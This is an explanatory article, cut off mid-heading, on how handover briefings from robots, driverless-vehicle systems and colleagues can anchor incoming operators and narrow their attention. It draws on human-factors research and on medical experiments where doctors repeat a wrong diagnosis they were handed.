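# Anchoring and tunnel vision caused by handover briefings

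## What is a handover briefing, and what can it leave out?

In a handover, one person or machine passes a task in progress, and responsibility for it, to another. Nurses hand over their patients at the end of a shift. A driverless car that cannot find a way past roadworks hands the problem to someone in a control room. The person who takes over, on site or remotely, is the incoming operator. The handover briefing is the spoken, written or machine-generated message that tells this person what has happened and what the current state is. Many briefings include a guess at what went wrong.

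If that guess is wrong, the operator may work on the wrong problem, and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first explanation received) and related biases can make it hard to give up that explanation. Even when the guess is correct, the operator may focus only on the problem it describes and miss a danger somewhere else. Few researchers have tested either effect on people who take over from robots, so most of the evidence comes from medicine and from studies of how people use automation.

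Hospital staff often call a handover a handoff. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines a handoff as a transfer of information, authority and responsibility that includes an opportunity for the receiver to ask questions. The receiver can easily lose that opportunity when the sender is a machine that has just failed.

### Advising a machine and steering it

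The incoming operator's role depends on the arrangement. In remote assistance, a person advises the machine, which keeps control of its own movements. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates it from afar. The state rules in the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* make the same distinction. A remote assistant gives information, advice or revised goals to a vehicle in a situation it cannot manage, while a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. The British standards body BSI (2023) adds that remote assistance is "event-driven", meaning that an event must occur before the human gets involved. Robot researchers usually call direct control "teleoperation", though some writers on cars use that word for both arrangements.

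American driverless-vehicle companies mostly describe their remote operators' work as assistance. These operators generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration, according to a report from Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies in 2026. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who answer specific requests from a robotaxi and give advice that its software can use or reject. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so.

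The vehicle's software can reject bad advice, but this protects only against dangers the vehicle can sense. If no sensor covers a patch of ground, the software has no basis for rejecting a suggestion to move there, and only the human can catch the mistake. A remote driver has this job from the start, because under the BSI definition the driver performs or completes the detection of objects and events and the response to them.

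### Why the incoming operator needs a briefing

A remote operator has usually not been watching the car before it requests help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or more than forty vehicles per assistant, and they do not monitor the cars continuously. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a remote-assistance interface for a control centre where requests for help join a queue and go to the next suitable operator. They write that this operator "usually enters a session without context". The car may be standing in a traffic lane when the session begins.

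Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine teleoperation experts to describe the steps of a takeover. The vehicle recognises a problem, sends a notification and brings itself to a safe state. The operator then receives the notification, assesses the situation and takes over. In the experts' version for remote assistance, the operator connects to the vehicle only after checking and confirming the notification, and so reads the message before seeing the picture from the vehicle.

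The camera picture also has limits. In *SPOT*, Fang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had ten operators steer a humanoid robot through a virtual-reality headset and made the robot drop the object it was carrying. Operators took an average of 20 seconds to recover the object with a conventional onboard view, 110 degrees wide and 70 high, and 11 seconds with a wide, stabilised view. They had been in control all along, so someone who joins after the object falls is unlikely to do better.

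At this point the operator lacks situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. These correspond to the three levels in a model by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies the model to someone who "drops in" on a vehicle. It finds that remote awareness is worse in most respects, because the operator gets indirect cues and lacks much of the sound, motion and timing that a driver on board would have. It also notes an advantage, which is that the operator may see data from sensors that no ordinary driver has. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied the second and third levels by stopping videos of driving scenes and asking ten viewers to describe what was happening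 and what could happen next.

A briefing is a shortcut to situation awareness, but it may not need to include a diagnosis. Wolf and Diermeyer had experts rate 57 kinds of information from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). For the moment of takeover, every expert gave the live camera picture a 2, while an explanation from the vehicle averaged 1.4 among the five who considered remote driving and 0.5 among the four who considered remote assistance. The interface Wolf and Diermeyer later built left the explanation out. The California DMV requires companies to describe how the data they share with a remote assistant promotes situational awareness. It gives camera feeds, vehicle speed and telematics as examples, but doesn't mention a diagnosis.

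Nine experts are too few to settle the question, and a diagnosis can also reach the operator through a menu of commands. Tener and Lanir assume that a stuck vehicle will usually recognise why it stopped, and in their interface each recognised reason brings up its own menu. For example, a fallen branch brings up "Bypass from Left". If the vehicle has mistaken the reason, the operator starts from the wrong menu, even if no one has written out the diagnosis.

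### Four kinds of content

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse humanoid robot stops while lifting a box down from a shelf. A remote operator who has been busy with another robot receives this briefing: "Right arm stopped during lift. Box caught on shelf lip. Step back and lift again." The robot's camera shows the shelf and the box, but a person is kneeling on the floor behind the robot, where its sensors don't reach.

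The blind spot is realistic, because even the wide view that Fang and colleagues built covers only the front half of the robot's surroundings.

A briefing of this sort may contain four kinds of content:

- Observations, meaning what sensors or people recorded. "Right arm stopped during lift" is an observation.
- A named cause, the explanation that the briefing gives as likely or certain. "Box caught on shelf lip" is an inference, although it has the same flat grammar as the observation before it.
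- A recommended action. "Step back and lift again" makes sense only if the named cause is right, and in this case it also moves the robot towards the person.
- A statement of what is not known. The warehouse briefing has none. "No view behind the robot" would have been one, and so would "cause not confirmed".

SBAR, a well-known hospital template, separates some of these under four headings: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A named cause would go under assessment, and the proposed action goes under recommendation. None of the headings is for what the sender does not know.

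Robots already write briefings. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for collecting rubbish in a mock home. A language model plans a robot's actions and sends a remote operator a request for help when one fails. A typical request is "The target object could not be found, so please grasp it instead." This includes an observation and a recommended action, but leaves out the cause of the failure and what the robot could not see.

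A fuller example comes from *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI agent controls a simulated robot arm and periodically summarizes the session for its own later use. The agent is instructed to include the position of every object, the state of the gripper, the next physical action, and each failed attempt with its conclusion about the cause. It is also told to take a new screenshot before moving, and to trust what it observes over the summary where the two disagree. *RoboARCade* therefore allows for errors in a briefing even when the same agent writes and reads it.

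### How a briefing comes to be wrong or silent

The argument for caution about briefings goes as follows.

1. A system can report only what it has sensed and represented.
2. The fault that stopped the system may also have damaged its account of why it stopped.
3. The briefing can therefore name a wrong cause, or only part of the cause.
4. It can also name the right cause and leave out another danger, because the system never detected that danger.

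How well a simulated robot's failure can be diagnosed depends heavily on which sensor the account comes from. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) made a simulated robot arm drop objects for one of three known reasons: a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A classifier that used the robot's force measurements picked the right reason 99 percent of the time. The best one that used camera images managed 55 percent, where chance was about 35. Part of this gap was built into the experiment, because the simulator does not draw grip force or weight, but a real camera does not capture those either. Pathak and Krishna then showed the images to six vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, and none did better than always guessing the most common cause. Four of the six did better than that when given ten lines of text with the force data, which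 the robot had already recorded.

Other causes do not show up in any sensor reading, so a diagnosis can be correct but too incomplete to act on. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that must turn a key with one hand while it pushes a door with the other. In 119 of 758 attempts, it failed because of both bad timing and too weak a push. Correcting the timing alone opened the door in 3 of those 119 cases, and easing the force requirement alone opened it in none. When the key hand was late, no passive reading of the sensors could show whether the push had also been too weak, because that depended on a hidden property of the lock. Acting on a single-cause diagnosis repaired 211 of 386 blocked attempts within two tries, while a policy of trying one correction first, then both if it failed, repaired 297.

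A language model's diagnosis can also depend on how the question is worded. Bonin and colleagues asked a model the same yes-or-no question in three phrasings, and its answers were nearly perfect with one phrasing but no better than chance with another. Pathak and Krishna moved the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the beginning. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type they tried, refusals to name a cause fell from between 78 and 100 percent to 6 percent or less. The models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. A confident diagnosis or an admission of ignorance from such a model therefore means little until someone has measured how often the model is correct.

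The step about damaged accounts is the easiest to overlook. In the rubbish-collecting experiment, Hasegawa and colleagues saw the robot drop an object without detecting the drop and then search for it repeatedly. Another time, the robot failed to recognise a piece of crumpled paper that the operator could see and pick up. The message "The target object could not be found" fits both events, and it would also fit an object that someone had taken away. The message comes from the detector that failed, so it cannot show that the detector is at fault.

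Robots can explain some failures well. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a system that explains failures using the robot's internal data. In tests, it correctly explained every failure to locate an object. It was right about 79 percent of the time on errors in the robot's stored picture of the world and 78 percent of the time on how to recover. A model that used only vision did considerably worse. This is good evidence that better access to internal data helps a system identify causes. The tests scored only explanations of the failure and how to recover from it, so the results are not evidence about dangers elsewhere in the room.

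Handover briefings can omit or distort information. In one hospital study reviewed in the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality handbook, shift reports matched the patient's actual condition 70 percent of the time and left things out 12 percent of the time. Another study tracked information on 12 fictional patients through five consecutive simulated handovers. When the handovers were only spoken, no more than 26 percent of the information survived, and false details were added. Using a printed sheet alongside the spoken report preserved at least 96 percent. However, a printed sheet preserves only what someone has written down, so it still lacks anything that nobody noticed.

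In the warehouse example, the operator is more likely to notice a wrong cause than an undetected hazard. Suppose the box is free and the arm stopped because a shoulder motor overheated. The operator has a fair chance of discovering that the briefing is wrong, because the camera shows the shelf lip where the box is supposed to be caught. Now suppose the box really has caught. Every statement of fact in the briefing is true, and a better diagnostic system would have produced the same briefing. The operator can confirm on camera that the box is caught and still step the robot back onto a person behind it whom the system did not detect.

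## How can naming a cause narrow a person's search?

The warehouse operator reads "Box caught on shelf lip" before seeing the shelf. The operator may then give that explanation too much weight, look only for evidence that fits it, stop looking too soon, pass the explanation on with more certainty than it deserves, or watch the shelf while something happens elsewhere. Psychologists and doctors have a name for each of these errors, but applying those names to robot operators is an inference from other fields.

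In the motor version of the warehouse case, an overheated shoulder motor stopped the arm. In the bystander version, the box really has caught and a person is behind the robot.

### Anchoring

Anchoring, the pull of a first value or explanation, can occur even when the value is arbitrary. In a classic experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. People who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, while people who saw 65 gave a median estimate of 45%. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

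Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and move away from it, but not far enough. A later version of this idea says they stop too soon because they move one step at a time and settle on the first answer that seems plausible. An operator who starts from "caught on shelf lip" might move to "caught on something else" and stop there, without considering the shoulder motor.

Bahník and Strack (2016) summarise a rival account in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. Comparing something with an anchor brings to mind information consistent with the anchor, and the final judgement then draws on that information. On this account, the word "caught" reminds the operator of other boxes that snagged on shelves, but not of past motor faults.

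Neither account has done well in recent tests. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) repeated a central experiment for the recall account and did not get its result. The adjustment account implies that people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) did not find this effect in four studies with 898 participants. In the largest study, 368 people answered questions such as the top speed of a house cat after seeing what they took to be another participant's answer. Those given only 7 seconds to respond took about 4 seconds on average, compared with 10 for the others, but the example answers influenced both groups to a similar degree.

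The effect of anchoring on numerical estimates is well established in standard experiments, but why it happens is not. In two of the four studies, participants answered in less usual ways and the effect mostly disappeared. An operator with more time won't necessarily abandon the first explanation. The experiments also tested numerical estimates, whereas a briefing names a cause. Doctors use "anchoring" more loosely to mean fixing on a first impression of a patient and failing to revise it, which fits a briefing better.

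### Confirmation bias and premature closure

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that fits an explanation already held, and to give that evidence more weight. *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (Croskerry, 2002), a catalogue of thirty biases for emergency doctors, suggests that one reason is that evidence against an explanation may mean starting the thinking again, which is more work. A teaching page from Columbia University gives the example of a young man with chest pressure on exertion and a sore rib that doesn't quite match the pain. The doctor orders an X-ray of the ribs, which can support the rib explanation, instead of a heart tracing, which could confirm or rule out another.

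In the motor version of the warehouse case, the operator zooms in on the shelf lip. The box is close to it, and a shadow between the two looks like contact. The operator now feels more certain, but the arm would stop with a box near the lip whether the box was caught or the motor was at fault. The motor's temperature would show which explanation is right, but the briefing gives the operator no reason to check it. The operator could still see on the camera that the box is free, if willing to read the picture that way.

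Premature closure means ending the search for explanations before the evidence justifies it. The Columbia page quotes a medical maxim about it: "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." The operator who accepts the shadow as proof and orders another lift has ended the search too early.

Doctors can also stop looking after a correct diagnosis. They call this "search satisfying", which means ending a search once it has found something. In one of Columbia's teaching cases, a mother brings in a five-year-old with a swollen eye and says the girl fell against a table. A scan shows a fracture above the eye, and the staff treat it and send the girl home. The next day a school nurse finds bruises on her back and legs, and X-rays show fractures in all four limbs at various stages of healing.

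This is the closest medical parallel to the bystander version. The operator checks the shelf and sees that the box has caught, which answers the only question the briefing raised. Looking for further causes of the stopped arm would not reveal the person behind the robot either, because that person did not cause the stop. The operator needs to search separately for dangers.

### Diagnostic momentum

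Diagnostic momentum is the tendency of a diagnosis to gain acceptance as it passes from person to person without new evidence. The term goes back at least to Croskerry's catalogue, which calls it "diagnosis momentum". In his account, it often starts with an opinion about a patient's symptoms, perhaps from a friend or relative. By the time the opinion has passed through a paramedic and a nurse to a doctor, it can look almost certain. Croskerry distinguishes this from premature closure, in which a single doctor can close a case too early, because momentum may build through several people.

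Croskerry's only reference for the entry is to his own conference talks between 1994 and 2002. The idea therefore entered the literature as an experienced doctor's description of what goes wrong, with no experiment to support it. He notes that few studies had examined such biases in medicine. Clinical trials have since tested whether doctors repeat a diagnosis they are given.

Diagnostic momentum could start in the warehouse with a software log that reads "possible obstruction". A first operator tries two lifts, fails, and writes "box caught, two lifts failed" for the next shift. The failed lifts look like extra evidence of a caught box, so the second operator starts with a diagnosis that sounds established. But an overheated motor would also have made the lifts fail.

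Naming a cause in a handover briefing may waste the main advantage of bringing in someone new. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) reviews cases in which people in control rooms and operating theatres held on to a mistaken view of a situation, and concludes that it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to change it. An incoming operator could be that person, but a briefing that passes on the old view makes the operator's view less fresh.

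### Attentional tunnelling

Attentional tunnelling means keeping attention on one display, object or problem for so long that one misses other important events. It concerns where a person looks, so it can affect an operator whose beliefs are all correct. In 1972 the crew of an airliner became so absorbed in a landing-gear problem that they stopped monitoring their altitude, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades.

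Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, reviews evidence for several causes of tunnelling, including compelling three-dimensional displays, managing a fault, and the complacency that automation can induce. All three could be present when someone puts on a virtual-reality headset to rescue a humanoid robot that normally works alone. According to *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025), researchers usually detect tunnelling by checking whether a person misses a rare event or does worse on other tasks.

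Telling the operator that bystanders come first may not be enough. In *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, people divided their time between a simulated robot arm and a process they had to control. They stayed longer on the harder tasks, and a task's priority had no effect on how much attention they gave it. If that carries over to real robots, an operator will keep attending to an awkward lift because it is difficult, regardless of what the safety rules prioritize.

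### Why the labels are hard to separate

Medical teachers do not apply these labels consistently. UCSF's *Primer 3*, a guide to clinical reasoning, explains confirmation bias as "tunnel vision", although any of the five mechanisms can make a person's search too narrow. Columbia classifies a case of missed meningitis as confirmation bias, then adds that it is also premature closure. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) cites an experiment in which experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases were present in the same case. There is also dispute about how much such biases contribute to real errors compared with gaps in knowledge.

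Different mechanisms lead to the same visible behaviour. An operator who orders a third identical lift may have adjusted too little, looked only for support, or stopped thinking about causes. Woods and colleagues avoid having to choose between these mechanisms by naming the behaviour, which they call fixation: a failure to revise an assessment despite opportunities to do so. Fixation can look like stubbornness, as when someone repeats one action and considers nothing else, but other people jump between many explanations without considering the right one, and still others explain away every sign that anything is wrong.

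In a recent experiment, a patient's suggested diagnosis swayed doctors, and the experimenters called the effect anchoring. Martínez and Martínez object that an anchor, in the original sense, can be arbitrary, like the number on the wheel, whereas a suggested diagnosis has a meaning. It gives the doctor a hypothesis, and the doctor may then look for support for it, which is confirmation bias. The experimenters did not record what the doctors suspected before they heard the suggestion, so the results cannot distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias. The same objection applies to "Box caught on shelf lip", which is as meaningful as any patient's suggestion.

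Martínez and Martínez propose separating the two biases with an experiment that independently varies whether the cue is relevant to the diagnosis and whether people form their own hypotheses before or after receiving it. Their example of a neutral cue is "you are the 47th patient today". The four conditions, adapted to the warehouse, would be as follows.

| | Operator lists possible causes before the cue | Operator lists possible causes after the cue |
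|---|---|---|
| **Neutral cue** | Sees the stopped robot, lists causes, then reads "Request 47 today" | Reads "Request 47 today", then lists causes |
| **Meaningful cue** | Sees the stopped robot, lists causes, then reads "Box caught on shelf lip" | Reads "Box caught on shelf lip", then lists causes |

A control group would get no cue. Any difference between the two neutral conditions would be due to anchoring alone. Comparing the two meaningful conditions would show whether a suggestion has more effect when it arrives before the person has any ideas.

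The neutral row might show no effect even if anchoring on explanations is real, because the number 47 can pull a numerical estimate up or down but doesn't suggest a snagged box or a hot motor. Martínez and Martínez also recommend recording what information people ask for, which may be the more useful half of the proposal. If operators who read "caught" repeatedly open the shelf camera and never open the motor temperatures, that is direct evidence of a one-sided search.

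The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For anchoring, Martínez and Martínez suggest fairly easy measures, such as pausing before the final decision or starting with several hypotheses. A designer could build these into the briefing. For confirmation bias, they suggest more demanding ones, such as deliberately looking for evidence against the leading explanation. These change what the operator does after reading the briefing, and they take time that an operator with a vehicle stopped in traffic may not have. Their article is an opinion paper, and the match between bias and remedy is less certain than it sounds. Röseler and colleagues found that a time limit does not strengthen anchoring, which gives some reason to doubt that a pause would weaken it. Neither kind of remedy targets attentional tunnelling, since an operator can carefully weigh three possible causes of a stuck arm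 and never look behind the robot.

### When following the briefing is rational

Ignoring the briefing would usually be a mistake. A named cause normally carries some information about the robot, because it comes from a system with access to force sensors and motor data, whereas the number on a wheel of fortune carries no information about Africa. If the system is right about this kind of failure 80 percent of the time, an operator who becomes 80 percent confident on reading its diagnosis has made no error. Tversky and Kahneman describe the mental shortcuts behind these biases as generally quite useful. Martínez and Martínez point out that an anchor can improve a judgement, for instance when a doctor starts from the known frequency of a disease.

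It can also be reasonable to keep a diagnosis when something doesn't fit. Woods and colleagues note that false alarms are common in many complex systems, and that a person who revises their whole explanation at every odd reading may never form a coherent one. A reading that is easy to identify after an accident as the one that should have changed the operator's mind may have looked like another false alarm at the time.

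The weight a briefing deserves therefore depends on how often its source is right, which the wording rarely shows. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, a diagnosis from force data was far more reliable than one from camera images, yet both could have been worded with the same confidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An operator who gives the briefing the right weight can still become too confident. The following numbers are made up to illustrate this.

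Suppose that only two explanations are possible, a caught box and an overheated motor, and that they are equally likely at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1. The robot's wrist sensor then records a jolt. Assume that such a jolt is four times as likely when a box catches as when a motor overheats. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by it:

- Odds after the jolt: 1 × 4 = 4 to 1 in favour of a caught box.
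- As a probability: 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80 percent.

The robot reports "Box caught on shelf lip". The operator knows that the system is right about 80 percent of the time in such cases and accepts odds of 4 to 1. The operator then opens the sensor display, sees the jolt, and thinks that it supports the briefing:

- Odds after counting the jolt again: 4 × 4 = 16 to 1.
- As a probability: 16 ÷ (16 + 1) = about 94 percent.

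The correct figure is still 80 percent, because the jolt is the reason the briefing named this cause. Once the operator has accepted the briefing, seeing the same jolt is equally likely under both explanations, so its likelihood ratio is now 1 and the odds should not change. The operator believes the chance of error is about 1 in 17 when it is 1 in 5.

If the second cue had been independent and just as informative, such as a separate contact sensor on the shelf, 16 to 1 would have been the right answer. Counting one piece of evidence as two is an easy mistake when a briefing leaves out the evidence for its diagnosis. Tversky and Kahneman observe more generally that people feel more confident when several inputs agree. But inputs often agree because they overlap, and overlapping inputs support less accurate predictions than independent ones.

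A box catches on a shelf about as often whether or not a bystander is kneeling behind the robot, so the jolt has a likelihood ratio of roughly 1 for whether someone is there. Even if the operator is certain that a box caught, their estimate of the danger behind the robot should not change.

### How doubt disappears over several handovers

Suppose the first operator passes on "box caught" as a personal conclusion. A second operator accepts it at odds of 16 to 1, then looks at the same jolt and counts it as evidence again. A third does the same.

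| Who holds the diagnosis | Odds they believe | Probability they believe | Probability the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| First operator | 16 to 1 | 94% | 80% |
| Second operator | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 80% |
| Third operator | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 80% |

Real people would probably shift their odds less at each step than in the table. Tversky and Kahneman report that in simple problems with coloured balls drawn from an urn, people shift their odds much less than the evidence warrants. The table therefore shows the direction of the error but probably exaggerates its size.

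A diagnosis can come to sound certain as people shorten it at each handover. "Probably caught, going by the wrist sensor" becomes "probably caught" and then "caught". The shorter versions are easier to pass on, but they drop first the evidence and then the uncertainty, which the next person needs to judge the diagnosis. By the third handover, the operator may also know that two colleagues accepted the diagnosis and count them as two more opinions in its favour, although both relied on the same jolt from the wrist sensor.

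To correct for this, the third operator would have to know that every message in the chain is based on a single sensor reading. Croskerry advises doctors to review the evidence whenever a patient arrives with a diagnosis, and to take particular care at shift changes.

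## Do doctors repeat a wrong diagnosis they are handed?

Doctors often repeat a wrong diagnosis they are handed, though how often depends on the case and on who receives it. In one experiment, a single sentence from a family doctor cut the share of medical students who recognised a heart attack from 92 percent to 27 percent. Other experiments found smaller effects, and a few found none. All of this evidence comes from medicine, where the person taking over is a doctor or student and the cause they are given is someone else's diagnosis.

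### One sentence from the family doctor

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, had 156 medical students in Basel each assess a patient with a simulated heart attack. The patient was a mannequin with a pulse, a moving chest and a loudspeaker, through which an experienced doctor gave scripted answers. The patient said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness, and that the family doctor had sent him to hospital. Students were randomly assigned to hear that the family doctor had judged the problem to be a medical emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Nothing else differed between the three groups.

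After four minutes a senior doctor came in and asked for the student's diagnosis. Students who had heard "pulmonary embolism" got a fifth minute, to make up for the time spent checking it. The scoring was generous, since a student who mentioned a heart attack as one possibility counted as correct.

When the family doctor gave no diagnosis, 48 of 52 students (92 percent) correctly diagnosed a heart attack, and 49 of 52 (94 percent) did so when given the right diagnosis. When given the wrong diagnosis, an embolism, only 14 of 52 (27 percent) were correct, and 31 (60 percent) repeated the error. One table in the article lists 21 correct students in this group (40 percent) instead of 14, but the drop is large either way. The right diagnosis could hardly improve the results, because nearly everyone recognised the heart attack without it.

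Meyer and colleagues then ran the scenario with 44 physicians, typically eight to ten years out of medical school. This time they compared only the wrong diagnosis with none. Of the 21 physicians who heard no diagnosis, 20 (95 percent) were correct, compared with 15 of the 23 (65 percent) who heard the wrong one. Six of those 23 repeated the embolism diagnosis (26 percent, although the article's abstract gives 19). The team had planned to recruit about 80 physicians but stopped at a scheduled halfway check because the difference was already clear. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overestimate effects, so the true gap for physicians may be smaller than 30 percentage points.

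### The same effort in a different direction

The wrong diagnosis affected which steps participants took much more than how many they took. Students who heard it asked a median of seven questions, the same as students who heard no diagnosis, and ordered or carried out about as many tests and treatments. The table shows the share of participants who took each of three steps. A D-dimer test helps to detect clots, doctors examine the legs because clots often form there, and nitroglycerin relieves pain from the heart.

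| Step | Students, no diagnosis | Students, wrong diagnosis | Physicians, no diagnosis | Physicians, wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered a D-dimer test | 0% | 42% | 17% | 52% |
| Examined the legs | 0% | 17% | 5% | 35% |
| Gave nitroglycerin | 48% | 8% | 76% | 21% |

Students with the wrong diagnosis were also less likely to request troponin, a blood test for heart damage (8 percent versus 27 percent), or to give aspirin (2 percent versus 17 percent). They would have tested the patient for a clot he did not have and left his heart attack untreated.

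Few participants tested the diagnosis they had heard. The script contained seven answers to questions about embolism, none of which supported it. The patient had no cough, no pain on breathing, no swollen leg and no recent operation or journey. Students asked a median of one such question and physicians a median of three. Participants who reached the right diagnosis had not asked noticeably more of these questions than those who reached the wrong one.

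Asking ordinary questions about the pain did predict a correct diagnosis. If asked, the patient would say that the pain felt pressing and constricting and spread to his left elbow and neck, which is typical of a heart attack. Asking where the pain spread predicted the correct diagnosis among both students and physicians, while asking what it felt like did so only among students. Students who had listed these two features in an earlier questionnaire on heart attack symptoms were no more likely to ask about them.

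Meyer and colleagues also counted everyone who either gave the right diagnosis or ordered a 12-lead ECG, a heart tracing that would probably have revealed the heart attack in time to prevent harm. Of the 23 physicians given the wrong diagnosis, 21 did at least one of these, including six of the eight who had named the wrong illness. Only 28 of the 52 students did. A plausible explanation is that experienced doctors order an ECG for almost any chest pain, whatever they suspect. This habit can protect a patient even when the doctor still believes the wrong diagnosis.

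### Naming the diagnosis first or last

If anchoring is the problem, moving the diagnosis to the end of a handover should help. An experiment published in 2024 tested this on 40 interns from Japanese teaching hospitals, who each listened to eight recorded emergency-department handovers. Half the interns heard the working diagnosis at the start of each recording and half heard it at the end.

Interns gave wrong answers about equally often whether they heard the diagnosis first (63 of 160, or 39.4 percent) or last (62 of 160, or 38.8 percent). With so few interns, the true effect of putting the diagnosis last could be anywhere from about 11 percentage points fewer errors to 10 points more.

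Whether the diagnosis was right mattered far more. Interns made errors in 20.6 percent of answers after a correct working diagnosis (33 of 160) and in 57.5 percent after a wrong one (92 of 160). The experimenters classed 48 of those 92 errors, or 52 percent, as diagnostic momentum. It is unclear how many of the 48 were caused by the working diagnosis, because an intern might have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided, and no group heard the cases without a working diagnosis. The right and wrong diagnoses also belonged to different cases. If the four cases with wrong diagnoses were harder, that would explain part of the gap.

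A misleading detail can also lead to a wrong diagnosis when it comes late in a case. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students written cases with a distracting detail at the beginning, at the end or not at all. In one case, the detail was a history of prostate cancer in a man with liver cirrhosis. Average accuracy was 27 percent without the detail, 11 percent when it came first and 17 percent when it came last. The difference between first and last could have been due to chance.

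The students read about 11 percent faster when the distraction came first, but not reliably faster when it came last. Al Essa and colleagues take this as direct evidence of premature closure, though they concede that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern. They had told the students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct, which may have encouraged the behaviour they were measuring.

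Just moving "Box caught on shelf lip" to the last line of the briefing therefore probably won't help much. The Japanese interns answered only after hearing everything, so their results do not cover an operator who commits to a view of the scene before the briefing arrives.

### Looking at the evidence and missing its meaning

In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) tested whether doctors who accept a wrong diagnosis have overlooked the evidence against it. They tracked the eyes of 19 residents (doctors in specialist training) reading 12 written cases. Each case came with a provisional diagnosis, supposedly from a colleague, which was right half the time. Every case appeared with the right diagnosis for some residents and the wrong one for others, so differences between the cases cannot explain the result.

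Residents diagnosed 57 percent of cases correctly when a colleague's suggested diagnosis was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. But they were not simply copying, since in 48 of the 112 readings with a correct suggestion, they replaced it with a wrong diagnosis of their own.

Eye tracking showed that residents who failed to correct a wrong suggestion still spent an average of 3.9 seconds on the findings that pointed to the right diagnosis. Residents who received the right suggestion and agreed with it spent 4.0 seconds on the same kind of finding, while those who corrected a wrong suggestion spent 6.3 seconds. This does not fit a simple picture of tunnel vision, because the unsuccessful residents looked at the crucial evidence for a normal length of time but apparently did not recognise that it deserved more. Average confidence stayed between 64 and 67 percent whether the suggestion or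 the final diagnosis was right or wrong, so it did not help identify errors.

In these cases all the evidence was on one screen, whereas Meyer's participants had to ask for it, and many never did. A remote operator may already see the shelf in the camera picture but may have to open a menu to check the motor temperature, so they could misjudge the evidence in view or fail to look up the rest.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found no effect on accuracy. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, wrote six referral letters to an emergency department and gave them to medical interns. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a wrong one and two only described the main complaint. The 39 interns in the main analysis scored 57 percent with a right suggestion,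 51 percent with a wrong one and 46 percent with none, differences small enough to be due to chance.

The suggestions led interns to consider fewer illnesses. They named an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 with a right one and 1.42 with a wrong one. Staal, Speelman and colleagues point out that a short list can matter later, because a doctor can more easily switch to an illness already under consideration if the patient's condition changes. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), a review of Swiss hospital records, also suggests that short lists are harmful. Among 52 patients with a diagnostic error, failure to consider the correct diagnosis contributed to the error in 40.

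Staal, Speelman and colleagues suggest that the wrong letters did so little harm because inexperienced doctors reason more analytically and so notice conflicts. This doesn't fit well with the results for Meyer's students, who were also inexperienced but did very badly. The difficulty of the cases is a more likely explanation. Meyer's students almost always recognised the heart attack unaided, so a wrong diagnosis could lower their accuracy a lot. The interns were wrong more than half the time without any suggestion, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

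Individual letters also gave very different results. When the patient had a twisted ovary, 2 of 12 interns recognised it when the letter suggested no diagnosis, 6 of 12 when it suggested a twisted ovary, and 2 of 15 when it suggested appendicitis. In a case of heart failure, all 12 interns were right with no suggestion, but only 11 of 16 were right when the letter suggested heart failure. Some of this variation is surely noise, since there were so few answers per letter, but it is still a reason not to treat any single percentage as the general effect of being handed a wrong diagnosis.

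### Experience, rudeness and wording

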